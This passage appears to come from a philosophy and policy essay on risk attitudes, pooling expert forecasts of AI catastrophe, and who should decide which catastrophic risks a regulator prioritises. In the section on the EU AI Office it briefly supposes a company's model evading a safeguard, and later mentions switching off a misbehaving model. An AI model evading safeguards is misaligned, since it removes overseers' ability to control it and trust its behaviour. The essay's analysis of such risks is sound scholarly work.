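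Two attractive principles conflict here. The first, ex ante Pareto, is that society should prefer one risky option to another if everyone affected does. This favours the modest tool. The second, statewise dominance, is that an option is better if it turns out better whatever happens. This favours the stronger tool for someone who judges outcomes by the number of lives saved.

An egalitarian could escape by denying that five lives in one town and none in the other is a better outcome than two in each. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, discusses a case that blocks this escape. It involves a lottery with 100 tickets and two people, Afryea and Beom-seok. Suppose each of them gets 0 units of welfare from nothing, 1 from $1 million and 1.5 from $5 million, and each has the risk function r(p) = p². Somebody has to choose between gambles E and F for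 both of them:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 | Worth to that person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E, Afryea | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.9851 |
| E, Beom-seok | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.0121 |
| **E, total** | **1** | **2.5** | **1** | |
| F, Afryea | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| F, Beom-seok | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.0150 |
| **F, total** | **1** | **2.5** | **1** | |

Afryea values E at 0 + 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 0.5. She prefers F because it gives her $1 million for certain. Beom-seok prefers F because a 10 per cent chance of $5 million is worth more to him than an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. People tend to make these choices in the Allais paradox, a puzzle from 1953, but nobody can make both by maximising expected utility. According to a review of Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, a philosopher can call such choices irrational, redescribe the outcomes until the choices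 fit the standard theory, or reject the theory, as Buchak does.

On every ticket, E and F produce the same two levels of welfare and differ only in who gets which, so nobody who cares about people equally can call either set of outcomes better. If each person's welfare under E is raised by 0.001 on every ticket, Afryea's value for E rises to 0.9861 and Beom-seok's to 0.0131, so both still prefer F. But E now gives 0.002 more total welfare than F on every ticket, with the same inequality between the two people. The director has to choose either E, which both of them reject, or F, which is certain to turn out worse. The philosopher Simon Blessenohl posed this dilemma in 2020.

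Afryea and Beom-seok have the same attitude to risk, so getting people to agree about risk wouldn't remove the problem. The conflict arises because each considers their own risk, while the two risks partly cancel out in the total. If both were neutral about risk, the conflict couldn't arise. Afryea would value the original E at 1.04 and prefer it to F. In general, if people share the same probabilities, the sum of their expected welfare equals the expected total. Mongin and Pivato (2018) explain that society can respect preferences both before and after uncertainty is resolved when the probabilities are given, but not when people form their own.

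### Whether to override them

If the director applies the average of people's risk functions to total welfare, she chooses E with the bonus and overrides both Afryea and Beom-seok. Pettigrew accepts this. In his view, a theory of value determines how good each outcome is, and the director only has to justify to people the attitude to risk she uses. She can tell Afryea and Beom-seok that she used their attitudes to risk, but to compare totals, while each of them was comparing his or her own prospects.

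Mogensen thinks they would be right to feel slighted. Even without the bonus, E does as well as F under any risk function, so a director who picked E couldn't claim that their attitudes had guided her. He argues that if the reason for using people's attitudes is to respect them, she should first work out what each gamble is worth to each person and then combine the results. That method favours F, at 1.015 against 0.9992 for E with the bonus. But F is certain to produce less welfare than E with the bonus, and Mogensen accepts that nobody can choose F while caring only about how good the outcomes are.

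Cibinel (2022), in *Risk Attitudes and Justifiability to Each*, tries to reconcile the two principles by considering the complaints people could make. Roughly, if the director imposes E, both people can complain that she took a risk for them that they didn't want. If such a complaint makes the outcome worse, E with the bonus may no longer turn out better on every ticket. In that case, she can choose F without breaking either principle. This has some appeal, since most people think it matters how a result came about. But somebody has to decide how bad a complaint is compared with a loss of welfare, and if complaints count for enough, hardly any loss would justify overriding one.

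Two years later, in *Welfare and autonomy under risk* (Cibinel, 2024), he examined what any answer of this kind would have to give up. Suppose two patients have a moderate illness. One medicine will completely cure one of them and leave the other ill, and each patient is equally likely to be the one cured. A second medicine will partly cure both. If the patients like risk, both prefer the first medicine, and if they dislike it, both prefer the second. Anyone who follows ex ante Pareto, dominance and equal concern for each patient must then judge a full cure for one patient better than two partial cures in the first case, and worse in the second. But each of these outcomes gives the patients the same welfare in both cases. Cibinel concludes that anyone who accepts these principles, and allows that people may reasonably differ about risk, must deny that welfare is all that matters in judging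 outcomes.

He then proved that anyone who gives up this claim but keeps ex ante Pareto and dominance has to reject one of two further principles. The first is that two outcomes are equally good if everyone is equally well off in both. The second is that a benefit with no risk attached counts the same whoever gets it, whatever their attitude to risk.

Someone who rejects the second principle might give a hospital's last bed to a cautious patient rather than a bold one because of the patients' attitudes to gambling, even though treatment would certainly help both equally. Someone who rejects the first might go as far as ranking outcomes only by whether everyone wanted the policy that produced them. If everyone wanted a gamble and it ruined them all, that outcome would rank above any result of the safer policy, even one in which they all flourished. Cibinel offers these as examples of how such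 theories go wrong, but leaves open whether someone could find a better theory.

Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, found a similar conflict in judging how well off a single person is. They show that no method can at once be rational, respect people's preferences and ignore attitudes to risk when there is no risk. One response is to let a person's attitude to risk affect how well off we judge her to be. Cibinel objects that if we care about a woman in pain, we should hope that the pain is mild and not care how she feels about gambling. He seems right, and a regulator would have trouble justifying to victims a measure of their injuries that depended partly on their attitudes to risk.

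Ex ante Pareto is most plausible in the cases Cibinel considers, where everyone has the same evidence, knows what is good for them and chooses rationally. The public a director serves rarely meets these conditions. If both towns preferred the modest tool because a newspaper had misreported the trial, she would have much less reason to defer to them. But if they understood the trial perfectly, she would be overruling people who had made no mistake.

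### Caution and human survival

Most people dislike risk, and Pettigrew used this to attack the argument that preventing extinction should come first because the future could be so good. Human survival is a gamble too, since a long future could be wonderful or terrible. He imagined four futures, measured in years of extremely happy life. The last column gives the weight that each receives from someone with the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, who would value an even chance of 100 birds or none at about 35:

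| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion years of misery | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 | 1.5 in 100 |
| Long but mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | About 99 in 100 | About 98.5 in 100 |
| A billion years of happiness | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100 million |

In Pettigrew's model, the happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, so someone neutral about risk should want humanity to survive. For the cautious person, the weight of the miserable future rises by half and the weight of the happy one falls more than three-hundredfold. The miserable future then counts about five times as much as the happy one, so the cautious person should prefer extinction. On this weighting, an imaginary charity working for a peaceful and painless end to humanity does better than one that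 tries to prevent extinction. If morality requires everyone to use an average attitude that gives more weight to cautious people, this may be the right charity even for those who enjoy risk.

Pettigrew doesn't urge anyone to donate to it. He expects many readers to conclude that one of the assumptions about value or morality is wrong, but he takes no position on what they should conclude. The result holds whatever the initial chance of extinction, but it depends on other assumptions. If art, science and other achievements made the happy future three times as valuable, the person in the table would want humanity to survive. A slightly more cautious person, with a power of 1.6, would not want humanity to survive even if those achievements made the happy future eight times as valuable.

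The model also leaves out charities that try to prevent a miserable future, which a cautious donor could support if misery makes survival a bad bet. Pettigrew's first charity raises the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000, which lowers the chances of the other three futures by about that proportion. A charity that cut only the miserable future's chance by the same proportion would do about 1.7 times as much good by the same cautious standard, because it would not make the happy future less likely. Nobody knows which charity would cost less, but the argument gives cautious people at least as much reason to prevent permanent tyranny as to welcome extinction.

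Mogensen objects to the argument's moral step, which moves from other people's attitudes to risk to what everyone ought to do. If respect requires the director to first work out what each gamble is worth to each person, she needs to know how well off that person would be in every outcome. For many future people there is no answer, because in some outcomes they never exist, and Mogensen thinks someone who never exists has no level of welfare, just as she has no height. Some philosophers instead set that person's welfare at zero, which would let the method work, but he finds this view not credible.

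The director could count only people who are certain to exist. This treats the living reasonably, but it leaves out nearly everyone in a billion-year future. She could instead calculate what a gamble is worth to each person assuming a particular population exists, and then apply the risk function again to the uncertainty about which population will exist. Mogensen gives an example in which this second method goes wrong. Adding one person with a life worth living to one of three possible outcomes, and making nobody else worse off, lowers the value of the gamble from 6.67 to 4.56. This happens because the extra person gives two of the outcomes the same population, so the method merges them and discounts for the risk within the merged group before it discounts for risk overall.

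He knows of no better method, but he doesn't prove that none exists. His objection also doesn't refute Pettigrew's other argument, which is addressed to people who are cautious themselves and think they should use their own attitude to risk in moral decisions. But it means that nobody can simply cite respect for future people as a reason for extreme caution on their behalf, or for wanting fewer of them to exist.

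### What the director can use

Most of the people the director's decisions will affect over the next ten years are already alive, so she can ask them about risk. She should ask about small chances of disaster rather than coin tosses. Two people who both value an even chance of 0 or 10 at 1.7 can still disagree completely about a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, because Buchak's suggested limit fixes only the middle of the curve. The director should also publish the weight she uses, so that the lawyer and the doctor can object to it.

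She should apply that weight only once, to the final range of outcomes. Suppose a programme has an even chance of producing a benefit of 4, and otherwise leads to a second stage with an even chance of 0 or 10. With r(p) = p², applying the weight once values the programme at about 2.6. If one department first values the second stage at 2.5 and head office then applies the weight again using that figure, the programme appears to be worth about 2.9. Applying the weight twice makes this programme look better, but it made the gamble in Mogensen's example look worse, so she can't correct for the mistake by adding a safety margin.

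Blessenohl's dilemma may arise less often in the director's work than in philosophical examples, because people can often share gains and losses afterwards. If the two towns agree that whichever has the right scanners will treat patients from both, each can expect about two and a half lives saved, and both should prefer the stronger tool. In the money lottery, Afryea and Beom-seok could agree to transfers that gave each of them what F would have given, plus part of the bonus. A compensation fund can similarly make up for lost income but can't compensate people who die, so the director may still have to choose between saving more people and respecting what everyone wanted.

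These results don't establish which attitude to risk is right for her, or which principle she should give up when two conflict. But her choice of attitude may matter less to her budget than one would expect from the philosophy. In the earlier model, she spends 73 of her 100 units on a 1 in 1,000 chance of 100 million deaths if she is neutral about risk. She spends 76 if she uses r(p) = p², 78 if she uses a power of 2.6, in line with Buchak's limit, and 81 if she multiplies the expected harm by five, as Daniel does. The researcher and the doctor can differ by as much as 58 units solely because they disagree about the odds, even if they have the same attitude to risk.

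## Combining different probability estimates

The director could settle the 58-unit disagreement by averaging the researcher's and the doctor's probability estimates, but the result depends on which average she uses. The ordinary average is about one in twenty, which gives catastrophe 93 of her 100 units in the budget model. The geometric mean is about one in 3,000, roughly 300 times lower than the researcher's estimate and 300 times higher than the doctor's, and it gives catastrophe 68 units.

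### Five experts and three middles

Suppose she asks five experts for the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, and they answer 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 50 per cent. She could combine the answers in three common ways:

- The average adds the five estimates and divides by five, which gives 12.2 per cent.
- The median is the middle estimate, 1 per cent.
- The geometric mean of odds first turns each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so that 10 per cent becomes 1 to 9, or 0.111. It multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and turns the result back into a probability.

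For the third rule, the odds are about 0.0001, 0.001, 0.0101, 0.111 and 1. Their product is about 1.12 × 10^−10, and its fifth root is 0.0102, which converts to a probability of 1.01 per cent. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) describes the same rule as averaging the logarithms of the odds.

The experts' estimates are the same in each case, but the combined estimate is twelve times higher under one rule than under the other two. The expert who said 50 per cent accounts for 82 per cent of the average. The 2023 survey of AI researchers produced a similar gap. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered one version of the survey's extinction question, with a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent.

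Small changes to the panel show who has influence under each rule:

| Change | Average | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.2% | 1% | 1.0% |
| Most worried expert says 90%, not 50% | 20.2% | 1% | 1.6% |
| Least worried expert says one in a billion, not 0.01% | 12.2% | 1% | 0.1% |
| A sixth expert joins and says 50% | 18.5% | 5.5% | 2.1% |
| A sixth expert joins and says 0.01% | 10.2% | 0.55% | 0.5% |

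Averaging the probabilities gives the most influence to the experts who give the highest estimates. The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of influence to whoever is surest that nothing will happen, and a single answer of zero makes the result zero whatever the other experts think. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts it as an advantage that this rule takes experts seriously when they give low probabilities. That is an advantage only if the expert has a good reason for saying one in a billion and not one in a million. Experts at either extreme can't move the median by exaggerating, but the director can change it tenfold by choosing a different sixth expert.

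### When each rule is right

*Every pooling rule has its world* (Tammet, Järv and Draheim, 2026) shows that averaging is correct when one of several possibilities holds and nobody knows which. If the director thinks exactly one of her five experts has the right model of AI, and each is equally likely to be right, the chance of catastrophe is 12.2 per cent. The geometric mean of odds is correct in other cases, such as when two experts have studied samples of the same size and she wants to know what the samples show on average.

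The geometric mean of odds also has the advantage of giving the same result whether the director combines the estimates before or after taking account of new evidence. Suppose an incident occurs that is ten times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. The researcher's estimate should rise from 10 to 53 per cent, and the doctor's from one in a million to one in 100,000. If the director averages their new estimates, she gets 26 per cent. If she had averaged their old ones and then updated for the incident, she would have got 34 per cent. With the geometric mean of odds, she gets about one in 300 either way.

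Averaging has a different advantage when there are more than two possible outcomes. It is then the only rule that keeps any probability all the experts agree on and makes the pooled probability of an event depend only on the probabilities they gave that event. No rule can have every attractive property, so the director has to decide which ones she needs.

The choice of rule is partly a value judgement. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) matches each rule to a way of rewarding forecasters for accuracy. Averaging corresponds to a score that treats 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent as nearly the same, while the geometric mean corresponds to one that treats them as very different. A director who cares about expected deaths might prefer averaging, because for a disaster that kills 100 million people, going from 0.1 to 1 per cent adds 900,000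 expected deaths, as many as going from 50 to 50.9 per cent.

The main argument for using the median is its track record. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) compares medians with averages on a set of forecasting questions, using an error score where lower is better. For superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, the median scored 0.1110 and the average 0.1123. For the general public, the scores were 0.1450 and 0.1586. The gap was probably larger for the public because they gave more careless answers, which distort a median less than an average. But the outcomes of these questions were soon known, and nobody has a comparable record for disasters that may happen once or never.

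### What the experts haven't told each other

All three rules can fail even when the experts agree. Mongin and Pivato give an example with three possibilities, which could be three explanations for a fault in an AI model. Two inspectors start by giving the explanations probabilities of 49, 2 and 49 per cent. One then runs a test that rules out the third explanation, and the other runs a test that rules out the first. Each now gives the second explanation 4 per cent, so the average, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 4 per cent. But if both tests are reliable, the second explanation is certainly right, because the tests together rule out the other two.

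Satopää and Ungar (2015) argue in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of different forecasts never makes the best use of the forecasters' information. They recommend "extremizing", which means moving the combined forecast further from what it would have been without the forecasters' evidence. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which a version of extremizing improved scores in forecasting tournaments.

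The usual version pushes forecasts away from 50 per cent, which could be disastrous for rare events. Suppose two experts both start at one in 1,000, and each independently finds evidence that raises the estimate to 1 per cent. Under the formula that Tammet and colleagues give for this case, the combined estimate should be about 9 per cent, higher than either expert's own, because each has evidence the other lacks. If the director multiplied the odds without allowing for the low starting point, she would get about one in 10,000. She therefore needs to know where the experts started and how much of their evidence they share. For AI catastrophe, they probably share most of it.

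### A bill that both sides want

Suppose a bill would keep new AI systems out of the north of a country and speed them into the south. If AI turns out to be dangerous, the north gains from its protection and the south suffers. If AI turns out to be safe, the north falls behind and the south prospers. Northerners think danger is likely and southerners don't:

| | If AI is dangerous | If AI is not dangerous | Own estimate of danger | Expects |
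|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | +2 | −3 | 80% | +1 |
| South | −3 | +2 | 20% | +1 |
| **Total** | **−1** | **−1** | | |

The north expects a gain of 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3 = 1, and the south expects the same gain with the outcomes reversed. Both groups therefore support the bill, even though their combined loss is 1 whatever AI turns out to be. Under ex ante Pareto, the director should approve it. In the diagnostic-tool case, she could attribute the conflict to the towns' caution, but here everyone is risk-neutral and the conflict comes entirely from the groups' different probability estimates.

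In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people want the same thing for conflicting reasons. In his example, everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its rich neighbour. One group hopes that foreign goods and customs will end the old way of life. The other expects only a little more trade, which would leave the old way of life intact. Mongin argues that their agreement gives an international organisation no reason either to build the bridge or to refuse. The director does have a reason to refuse the bill, because she knows the total will fall.

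This seems to be a problem for the incompletely theorized agreements that Stix and Maas recommend, in which people also support a policy for different reasons. Metschl's *Agents in Discord* describes a test from the philosopher Isaac Levi that helps separate good agreements from bad ones. Each person keeps their own values but recalculates using everyone else's probabilities. The north expects −2 from the bill when it uses the south's probabilities, and the south expects −2 when it uses the north's, so the bill fails the test. A duty to report AI incidents would probably pass, because the lawyer would want a record of wrongful refusals whether the chance of catastrophe was one in ten or one in a million.

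The director can't rescue the bill with a better pooling rule, because the total is −1 at every probability. In 1979 Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser proved that the problem is general. Suppose a group combines its members' probabilities, separately combines their values, and chooses the option with the highest expected value. No such method will always choose what all the members prefer, unless it makes one member a dictator. Metschl explains a closely related result, in which a dictator is someone whose probabilities or values become the group's whatever the others think.

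So the director has to give something up, and the best candidate seems to be the requirement to respect unanimity based on contradictory forecasts. The economists Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed that society should be required to respect unanimous preferences only where people agree on the relevant probabilities. If society does that and also maximises expected value, its probabilities must be a weighted average of its members'. This is a serious argument for averaging, although it doesn't determine the weights. Mongin and Pivato point out that the proposal still goes wrong in cases like that of the two inspectors, who agree on 4 per cent and would agree on a bad repair.

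### How forecasters pool their estimates of AI risk

Organisers of large AI forecasting projects mostly combine forecasts by taking the median. In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters to predict threats to humanity. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had been resolved. On those, the median was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The median did not clearly beat a simple formula that assumed current trends would continue.

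Pooling also can't remove a mistake that most forecasters share. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3 per cent chance and experts 8.6 per cent. Both groups also underestimated AI on three other tests, the superforecasters by more. Across all the settled questions, however, the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' smaller errors on AI don't justify giving them extra weight on catastrophe. Forecasters' accuracy on those questions also had almost no relation to their estimates of long-term risk.

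The same institute now runs a standing panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, reported the first three rounds of forecasts from 339 experts. They generally give medians, but use averages when experts divide 100 per cent among several scenarios, because the medians might not add up to 100. On average, the experts gave a 23 per cent chance that by 2030 AI progress would look "rapid" and 28 per cent that it would look "slow", which leaves 49 per cent for "moderate". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys are sensitive to how questions are worded, who takes part and any number participants have just seen. It suggests that asking the same panel repeatedly may help separate real changes of mind from noise.

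In May and June 2026 the panel considered an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the people alive within five years. These were the median expert's estimates, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for the two later dates, but by 2030 it is more than twelvefold. Splitting the question this way is useful because the disagreement about catastrophe is partly about how fast AI will improve, and the director will learn that much sooner than the rest.

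It also gives her a case where averaging is plainly the right rule, since only one scenario can come true. If the risk by 2100 under moderate progress is between 2 and 10 per cent, weighting the three scenarios by the panel's late-2025 odds gives an overall risk of about 4 to 8 per cent. The panel gave those odds before the incidents of summer 2026 and might well think rapid progress is more likely now, which would raise the overall risk.

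Similar questions could come up in the EU's Signatory Taskforce. Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI set up the taskforce to help them apply the code consistently, and the EU's AI Office chairs it, according to the European Commission. At its fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office discussed how information about how people use models and how the models behave could support assessments of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*.

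A median would be a poor way for the AI Office to combine the companies' risk forecasts. If one company had seen its model evade a safeguard and the others had seen nothing, its forecast might be the only one worth much, but a median would discard it as an outlier. Companies also have an interest in reporting low numbers, and if most of them understated the risk, the median would fall too. The AI Office would do better to collect the evidence behind each forecast before combining them.

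### Whether talking helps

The two inspectors could solve their problem in a minute by comparing tests. In theory, everyone should be able to resolve differing estimates by talking. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start from the same probabilities, their later estimates must be equal if each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on.

People who argue about AI don't behave like this. The Delphi panel was still divided after three rounds, and participants in the 2022 tournament had four months and a financial or other incentive to share their best arguments, yet neither side changed the other's views much. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they needn't worry about soon being proved wrong. They point out that those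 most worried about AI made extreme forecasts only for the distant future, and overestimated how worried others were. The first of these facts is weaker evidence than it looks, because someone who expects dangerous AI in 2050 should make ordinary forecasts for 2025.

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people, half sceptical about AI catastrophe and half concerned. They spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics' median estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. The gap shrank by a fifth in percentage points, but by only about 8 per cent on the logarithmic scale that the geometric mean of odds uses. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had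 changed their estimates.

Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. They looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and that would change their minds, but one of the best they found was expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to large mammals when humans arrived, but both sides already knew both of these things.

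The two groups were much closer about the next thousand years. The sceptics put the chance that AI would eventually cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being at 30 per cent, and the concerned group put it at 40 per cent. They disagreed mostly about when. The median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, and the median concerned participant expected this in 2045. This matters to the director because someone who expects trouble in four centuries has little reason to hire inspectors now but might fund long-term research.

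Arguments do change the estimates of people who haven't heard them before. At a Harvard book event in March 2026, Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that superhuman AI would kill everyone, and the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares found that among the 15 people who knew a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Among the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. The audience had chosen to attend and heard mainly one side, so the result is weak evidence of which way a balanced discussion would push people. But it suggests that a director who polled the public just after such an event would get a different answer from one who polled a month earlier.

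### When to keep the range

If the five experts still disagree after discussion, the director may not need a single estimate. Suppose a safeguard would cut the chance of a disaster that kills 100 million people by a tenth of its current level. It would save 1,000 lives in expectation on the lowest of the five estimates and five million on the highest. If it would also cause 500 deaths by delaying new medicines, everyone who wants to save the most lives should support it, whichever estimate they accept. The director can publish all five estimates and go ahead with the safeguard.

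If the safeguard leads to 300,000 deaths, her decision depends on the pooling rule. The average estimate implies that the safeguard saves 1.2 million lives, while the median and the geometric mean imply about 100,000. Publishing only one figure would hide this from both the doctor and the researcher.

A range also represents opinion more accurately when people fall into two camps. If the director averaged the estimates of the sceptics and the concerned group from the 2023 project, she would get about 10 per cent, which would badly misrepresent both groups. But even a range of experts' best guesses leaves out how unsure each expert is. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in their panel's forecasts, and individual forecasters' own uncertainty for the other 49 per cent.

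Ranges have a weakness too, because the most extreme estimates set the ends. One new expert who says 99 per cent nearly doubles the top of the range, and a director who always plans for the top lets that expert determine her decision. She can reduce the expert's influence by reporting the middle half of the estimates alongside the full list.

She will still need one number to divide her budget, and there is no neutral way to get it. For experts who hold rival theories of how AI will develop, I think averaging is the most justified rule, even though it favours the more alarmed experts. It would be a poor rule for a panel that had recruited its own members or included people who hadn't thought about the question. She should announce her rule before she sees the estimates, because anyone who has seen the five numbers can work out which rule gives the answer they want.

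## Who should decide which risks come first

Announcing the rule in advance stops the director from picking the answer she likes, but it doesn't explain why she should be the one to choose the rule. When she averages the experts' estimates or sets aside 20 units for the lawyer and the others, she is deciding for millions of people who have never discussed the choice.

### Cremer and Kemp's complaint

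In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that people who study human extinction make choices like these all the time and seldom say so. They criticise the "techno-utopian approach", their name for the combined beliefs that technology should carry humanity on to better forms of life, that the best world is the one with the most total well-being, and that the far future matters more than anything happening now. They point out that Nick Bostrom's early work counts a failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. A billion peaceful and equal years without major new technology would therefore count as one, as would a nuclear war that killed everyone.

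Most people would probably find that list odd. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which 23.6 per cent of philosophers sided with consequentialism, the theories that judge actions by their results, and only some of those philosophers would want to maximise total well-being. Cremer and Kemp admit that an unpopular view can still be true, but they object to a small group with an unusual view advising governments as if it spoke for humanity. Vaguer definitions make this harder to notice, because a threat to "humanity's potential" sounds neutral when nobody specifies what humanity could become.

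Cremer and Kemp's remedy, restated in a revised version (2024), starts with researchers being open about their moral and factual assumptions. They would also separate the study of how likely extinction is from arguments about how bad it would be and what kind of future is worth having. A scientist can estimate the chance that a virus kills everyone without deciding whether unborn people count. This separation works well for extinction, which hardly needs defining, but less well for catastrophes, because the director has to choose which harms count before anyone can estimate their probability. Cremer and Kemp accept that some value judgements will always remain.

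They also want more varied methods. Many writers on extinction list hazards and ask whether each could kill everyone. Researchers who study natural disasters look at the hazard, who is exposed to it, how vulnerable they are, and what damage the response might do. For an AI attack on a power grid, these might be the model, the hospitals on the grid, their lack of generators, and a panicked government order that also shuts down the phone network. A regulator who studies only the model might overlook the hospitals' need for generators.

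The last part of the remedy is democratic control. Cremer and Kemp want assemblies of ordinary citizens to examine proposals for reducing extreme risks, and a wider public to approve them. They argue that the future belongs to everybody, that varied groups reason better than uniform ones, and that voters would stop the worst ideas, such as sacrificing a billion living people to slightly improve the odds of an intergalactic civilisation.

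The claim about varied groups rests partly on a result by Lu Hong and Scott Page, in which a diverse team of problem-solvers outperforms a team whose members are individually better. But everyone in their model recognises a better solution when somebody finds it. The researcher and the doctor can't do that, because they disagree about which outcomes are better and neither can test in advance whether a policy would prevent extinction.

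The claim that voters would stop the worst ideas is stronger, though not as strong as Cremer and Kemp suggest. They warn that fear of extinction could be used to excuse emergency powers, and they discuss Bostrom's scheme in which everyone might wear a tracking device with cameras and microphones. They also cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where leaders used more emergency provisions, after accounting for the size of the disaster. Part of the reason may be that leaders use such powers when a response is already going badly. But the Patriot Act, one of their main examples of overreaction, went through an elected Congress 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Elections alone didn't prevent it, which is presumably why Cremer and Kemp want deliberation as well as votes.

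### Rare disasters, secrets, speed and the unborn

The researcher might answer that the public is bad at thinking about rare disasters. *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk* (Nathan and Hyams, 2021) mentions one study suggesting that people don't consider human extinction uniquely bad, and another suggesting that they don't expect it within 500 years. People tend to judge probabilities by counting past cases, and human extinction has none. Voters' refusal to pay for pandemic preparation fits this pattern.

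But the pattern doesn't favour experts as clearly as the researcher would like. Cremer and Kemp point out that many people make the opposite complaint, that citizens are far too wary of nuclear power and genetically modified organisms. In a survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, American voters also rated AI's risks as more likely and more damaging than AI experts did. The public seems unwilling to put such fears ahead of this year's bills, and elected politicians share that weakness because they want to be re-elected. If this weakness disqualifies voters, the researcher would have to take the decision away from parliament too.

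A better objection is that some information must stay secret. A regulator cannot ask a public meeting whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work, but she can ask how long a delay to new medicines would be acceptable in return for halving the chance of an engineered pandemic. Citizens can answer that without seeing the instructions, though they would have to trust whoever supplied the figures. Cremer and Kemp offer a reasonable warning from the nuclear age, when the American government used the threat of war to justify far more military secrecy, and it is doubtful how well that secrecy stopped weapons from spreading.

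Deliberation is also slow. An assembly that meets over several weekends can't decide whether a laboratory should switch off a misbehaving model this afternoon. It can decide beforehand who may give that order and under what conditions, and the power could lapse after 60 days unless a second panel renewed it. Rules set in advance don't help much with a danger nobody foresaw, so the director needs some discretion and should have to explain afterwards how she used it.

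People who don't exist yet can't attend an assembly. Cremer and Kemp reply that voters will resist any disaster that might kill them, which also protects later generations. But a catastrophe in 2235 wouldn't kill today's voters, so this argument doesn't cover it. Some governments have tried commissioners who speak for future generations. A commissioner couldn't have one vote for each person she represented, because Bostrom's 10^16 future people would outvote the living by more than a million to one. If she could instead delay a decision and demand reasons for it, she could raise future people's interests without all power going to whoever claimed to know what they wanted.

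### How officials say decisions get made

All these objections compare democratic control with careful decisions by experts, but such decisions may not be the real alternative. Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020 about how governments handle catastrophic risk from AI and biotechnology. The interviewees included officials from the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, and people from companies and campaign groups. Nathan and Hyams found them through trusted contacts and then through those people's contacts, so the sample may lean towards people who already took the subject seriously. They don't claim that their findings apply to policymakers in general.

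Most of the experts' comments were sceptical. A UN specialist in health security said in early 2020 that if a crisis came tomorrow, it would be too late to prepare. In late 2019, an expert who had advised governments expected the world to take pandemics seriously only after one had happened. Several blamed short-term incentives, such as budgets that went to whatever was in the news. Another compared lawmakers to single parents with three jobs, who have no time for anything but the next problem. This explanation blames overwork rather than the selfishness usually attributed to politicians, and overwork is easier to fix because legislators can hire help.

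The interviewees were more hopeful about what individuals could do. One, who tried to influence legislators, had persuaded a senior aide in Congress to take an aspect of catastrophic risk more seriously. He then helped the aide change a few words in a directive, and a significant amount of money went to research on the ethics of the subject. He said the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it.

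The money may have done a lot of good. But the housing lawyer had no chance to argue for spending it on something else, and a lobbyist for a software company could use the same method. This success story is an example of the kind of influence Cremer and Kemp feared.

Some interviewees also thought the phrase "global catastrophic risk" frightened senior officials, and one suggested "tail end risk mitigation" instead. The duller phrase might get a proposal through a ministry, but few voters would realise it referred to risks that could kill them. Nathan and Hyams suspect that the alarming phrase works better where reform needs public support, as any reform that depends on cooperation between rival states would.

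Interviewees also said that some policymakers deferred too readily to scientists, and that some scientists assumed that knowing a technology made them experts on policy. A Commission official said that "foresight" exercises could reveal the values hidden in technicians' recommendations, and that politicians were then more willing to make the decision themselves.

### Matching the procedure to the problem

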